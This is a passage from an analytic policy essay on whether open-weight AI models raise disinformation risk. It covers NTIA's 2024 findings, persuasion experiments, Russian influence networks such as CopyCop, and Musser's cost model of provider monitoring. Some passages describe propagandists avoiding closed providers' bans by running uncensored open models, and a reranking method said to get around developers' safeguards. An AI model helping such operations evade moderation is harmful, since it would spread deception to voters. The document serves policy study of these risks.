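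The most serious attempt to meet the test concerned biological weapons. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security cited the review by Kapoor and colleagues and acknowledged that, in several small studies so far, people with access to leading language models did not plan biological attacks significantly better than people with only search engines. It then gave reasons to expect this to change. In OpenAI's study, experts with GPT-4 scored slightly higher on all five measures, although the differences were not statistically significant. Nobody had yet tested models trained specially on virology papers, and automated laboratories were reducing the need for hands-on skill.

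A similar study of disinformation could give some teams an open model, others a closed one and others only older tools, and compare how many people each team deceived. Researchers could run it with volunteers. They would find it harder to reproduce a real platform, with its moderators and competition for attention, where supporters of the bottleneck argument expect most campaigns to fail.

MIRI would not have waited for such results. It wanted to set a precedent that developers release weights only when they can be confident that the release will not cause significant harm, which would put the burden of proof on the developer. MIRI had much more powerful systems in mind. It thought that current models probably did not pose catastrophic risks, and it counted their value to outside safety researchers as a reason to make them more open.

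## The points of disagreement, NTIA's findings and later evidence

NTIA's report, published in July 2024, recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict their release for now. The report took no side on disinformation, calling assessments "mixed" on whether open models with the capabilities of the time posed risks distinct from those of proprietary ones. Researchers have since learned a good deal about how propagandists use AI, but much less about whether it helps them.

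### What NTIA concluded

NTIA at first sounded more certain about political deepfakes, writing that open models had already introduced marginal risk to the democratic process. A few paragraphs later, it wrote that current open dual-use models "may not substantially exacerbate" the creation of deepfakes, because people could already make them with closed models, though the risk might grow. Both statements could be true if the first is about small open generators and the second only about models above 10 billion parameters. But people can also use closed models instead of small open generators, so NTIA's reason for doubting that larger open models add much risk also weakens its first claim.

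NTIA's examples don't settle the disagreement over open models and disinformation. The forger behind the Biden robocalls used a proprietary voice model, and NTIA did not name the model behind the fake Zelensky video. Only the Indian case clearly involved open models. Campaigners for Prime Minister Narendra Modi and other politicians used them to make synthetic videos and address voters by name, which raised fears that the public could not tell real material from fake. NTIA added that, according to some accounts after the election, those fears had not come true and AI had helped politicians speak to voters in India's 22 official languages.

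NTIA cited EPIC on deepfakes and Access Now on disinformation. It said there was evidence that people were already using open models to create disinformation-related content, but the footnote gives only Access Now's warning about what malicious actors could "potentially" do.

NTIA drew the sceptical case from published research, citing Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, the review by Kapoor and colleagues, and Carnegie Endowment researchers who argued that disinformation long predates AI and that AI may help people fight it. The joint letter organised by Mozilla and CDT had also quoted Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, but NTIA's chapter cited the letter only on the benefits of openness. Someone who read only these footnotes could easily think that advocacy groups, unlike academics, feared open models.

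NTIA was much firmer about sexual imagery. It found that open models increased the marginal risk of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, compared with closed models and older technology. Most such AI-generated material came from open models, and making realistic fakes had previously taken considerable skill and time. NTIA acknowledged that the fake images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model.

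A fake intimate image harms the person in it even if few people see it, while a fake of a candidate has to reach and mislead voters to do harm. This explains the difference better than model size does, because small generators produced the sexual images too.

### Does cheaper content matter?

Sceptics argue that propagandists struggle to reach and persuade people, so cheaper content is of little use to them. Researchers have tested persuasion more thoroughly than reach. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,221 US adults in December 2021. They took six articles from covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. Respondents read articles on two of the topics and gave their opinions on the other four without reading anything. Those opinions served as the control.

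| What respondents read | Share who agreed with the article's main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| All GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, minus two of the 18 that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from prompts a fluent English speaker had edited | 46.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each topic, from edited prompts | 52.7% |

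GPT-3 was a closed model, so the experiment supports a claim about AI in general. Open models have since overtaken it, and a propagandist could presumably get similar results from one now. The larger problem is that the researchers showed people the articles and asked for their opinions straight afterwards, whereas on a real platform most people might have scrolled past. Goldstein and colleagues did address the distribution argument. They argue that money saved on writing can go towards fake accounts and convincing websites.

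*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a real campaign run through DC Weekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet. Its operators copied articles from other sites almost word for word until September 2023, when they began rewriting them with GPT-3. Daily output rose to 2.4 times the level of the site's busier months before the change. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The researchers could not rule out that something else had changed at the site at the same time.

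The rewritten articles mostly served to make DC Weekly look like a working newspaper. The harm came from a dozen or so carefully invented stories. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one claiming that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

A larger Russian network, CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, works in much the same way. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* describes the network's strong technical links to DC Weekly and puts its output at more than 19,000 articles a month. Very few people seem to have noticed these articles. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* reports that, as of early June 2024, the network's new AI-generated content had received little or no amplification on social media.

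The pattern was similar a year later. According to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the network set up 35 new sites aimed at Americans, but only six had carried its own fabrications or come up on social media. The other 29 just republished news. This is good evidence that distribution is the bottleneck, since articles that cost almost nothing to produce did not bring readers.

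CopyCop's targeted fakes spread much further, because sympathetic influencers shared them. Cheap articles may have helped a little by making the sites look genuine. Recorded Future reported that the network's stories routinely reached levels three and four on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation spreads. At level four, a story has moved beyond social media into the mainstream press. The scale does not measure how many people believed the story.

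The sceptics' position on persuasion has weakened. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, some open and some closed. The researchers measured how far participants' views moved on a 100-point scale, relative to a control group. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than a written message from the same model, and over a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

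Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, more persuasive. At each turn it wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They concluded that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and get around developers' safeguards.

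The experiment falls slightly short of that because the second model was a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations. A propagandist could probably use an open model for this too, but would still need a lot of data on what changes people's minds.

Some of the results are less worrying. Tailoring arguments to the individual made them only 0.43 points more persuasive on average, although the study did not test whether AI helps foreign propagandists write like locals. Telling a much larger Llama model to use fabricated information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

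In a later study, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI moved political attitudes 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. AI also out-persuaded debaters who had since received extra coaching, but not when the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds. All the models in these tests, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were closed.

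Both studies paid people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues described attention as a "critical bottleneck", since it is unclear whether people would sit through a long political argument with a machine unpaid. The original bottleneck argument, however, was about posts. Arguing with 10,000 voters one at a time takes a great deal of labour, which AI can supply to a propagandist.

Evidence from elections is thinner. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan examined cases of AI use in that year's elections around the world and found no deceptive intent in half of them. They thought people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Both had argued this before the elections, but they tested it against cases that journalists at *Wired* had compiled.

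The fakes have continued. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) describes false claims about three Democrats before the US midterms. The article is evidence of an attempt to influence voters, but it does not show that any voters changed their minds.

### Does monitoring deter anyone?

Closed providers can ban propagandists, but a ban matters only if the propagandists have no alternative. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, tried to estimate the costs involved. Reports and job advertisements from Russian propaganda outfits suggested that workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour, at an average cost of about 44 cents per post.

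With a language model, the worker checks drafts instead of writing them. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *L* the number of posts a person can write in an hour, *α* how many times faster checking is than writing, *c* the computing cost of a draft and *p* the share of drafts that are usable. The model saves money when:

(*w* / *αL* + *c*) / *p* < *w* / *L*

The left side is the cost of a usable post with AI, and the right side is the cost of one written by hand. The midpoints of Musser's ranges are a wage of $5.47 an hour, a writing speed of 15 posts an hour, checking that is six times faster than writing, and computing at about one cent a draft. At these values, each draft costs about 7 cents. If three in four drafts are usable, a post costs a little over 9 cents, compared with 36 cents by hand. Over the full ranges, Musser found that using a model breaks even on average when about one draft in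 four is usable. If three in four are usable, it saves about $3 million over ten million posts, with a 95% interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

Monitoring reduces that saving. Musser assumed that each ban takes a worker between half an hour and two hours to get around, at an average cost of $6.84. If writing by hand is the only alternative, a provider has to detect about 4% of outputs before the propagandist stops using the model. Monitoring can add at most about $3.5 million to the cost of ten million posts, because beyond that point human writers are cheaper.

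If there is a decent open model, the propagandist switches to it much sooner. Musser gives two estimates of the most that monitoring can then cost over ten million posts:

- under $250,000, if both models produce usable drafts more than half the time and the open one does 90% as well as the closed one;
- $740,000 on average, if 75% of the closed model's drafts are usable and 70% of the open model's.

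These figures are hard to reconcile. The two models are closer in quality in the second case, so switching should be cheaper and the figure should be lower. With midpoint values, Musser's own formula gives less than $100,000. But all of these amounts are well below $3.5 million, so the conclusion that open models undermine monitoring still holds.

The same analysis limits how much open weights can be worth to a propagandist. A saving of $3.5 million on ten million posts is 35 cents a post, which would matter to a small contractor but hardly to a government. Musser's figures also leave out the cost of distribution.

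The calculation also leaves out a provider's ability to publicise an influence operation it catches. In October 2026, OpenAI published a report on an operation it called Dark Clark, which was run from Russia and aimed at Latin America. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) recounts that the operatives impersonated officials, ran a fake research organisation and planted false stories in real media outlets. They used ChatGPT to translate and edit material and to write reports for their superiors. Such an operation might recover from losing an account in an afternoon, but publicity could make its fake organisation unusable.

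CopyCop is the best-documented case of a propagandist choosing open weights. Recorded Future judged that CopyCop was likely running uncensored versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on its own servers. One CopyCop article included a stray note from the model giving its knowledge cutoff date, which roughly matched Llama's. Recorded Future believes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely operates CopyCop's sites. Dougan had spoken publicly about an uncensored Llama model, and a script visible in one of his television interviews used a program for running models locally. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence and hedged its identification of the model, but these clues fit together well.

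DC Weekly had used a closed model in 2023, so the people around these sites seem to have moved from closed to open models. Musser predicted this switch, though the reason may have been different. Dougan complained that Western models were biased and wanted to fine-tune one on articles from TASS, the Russian state news agency. He wanted output that favored Russia, which is closer to what Access Now and other commenters had warned about than to a calculation about bans.

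The quality of his content suffered as a result. Recorded Future thought that the uncensored models made it harder to avoid embarrassing mistakes, and the sites published model-generated notes saying that the instructions were unclear.

In November 2026, two news reports, *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) and *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (Hock, 2026), drew on messages hacked from Dougan's devices. Hock reported that the messages confirmed funding from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank. An associate whom earlier media reports had linked to Russian military intelligence regularly sent proof of payment for the fake websites in 2022 and 2023. Hock did not report which AI model the network used.

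Other Russian groups have stayed with closed models. SC Media's *Russian influence operations shift focus to US and Europe, leveraging AI* (2026) summarises Google research in which Russian cyber groups used ChatGPT and Gemini extensively, mainly to write malware and set up attacks. Nobody can tell from such cases whether propagandists use open or closed models more, because OpenAI and Google can search their own records for abuse, while outsiders learn about a privately run model only when its operator is careless or talks about it.

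### Who has to prove what?

NTIA's *Policy Approaches* sets out three options. The government could restrict the release of weights through bans, export controls, licences or staged release; monitor models and prepare to act; or accept and even subsidise openness. *Policy Approaches* bases its case for restriction on biological weapons and rival states. It mentions disinformation only in a footnote to the third option, which quotes Google's comment that open models might accelerate it.

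NTIA chose monitoring because it thought the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out. This was a compromise between MIRI, which wanted developers to show that a release was safe, and the Stanford HAI group, which wanted evidence of risk first. NTIA left developers free to release, but made the government responsible for looking for that evidence. NTIA acknowledged that monitoring would be expensive, might burden small companies and, if done badly, could waste public money without reducing the risk much.

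The later evidence would not meet the Stanford group's standard for disinformation. CopyCop's use of Llama is reasonably well established, but nobody has shown that it misled more people with Llama than it could have with a closed model. The clearest measured increase in a real campaign's output, at DC Weekly, came from GPT-3, a closed model.

A restriction based on the executive order's definition would not have covered the 8-billion-parameter model CopyCop used, because that model is below the definition's size threshold. A new rule could set a lower threshold, but it could not recall the copies of Llama 3 that people already have.

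This case also gives some support to MIRI's position. Recorded Future identified the model partly because Dougan kept discussing his work in public. A more discreet operator might leave no trace, so a government that waits for proof of harm could wait a very long time. Monitoring could still show what new models can do, since experiments like Hackenburg's can measure an open model's persuasiveness soon after its release, even if they cannot show who is using it.

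NTIA's advice was not binding, and less than six months after the report came out, President Trump rescinded the executive order that had called for it. In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which favoured NTIA's third option, encouraging open models and leaving decisions about release to developers. The plan retained some monitoring and called for the Commerce Department to help evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks. It also called for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on managing AI risks.
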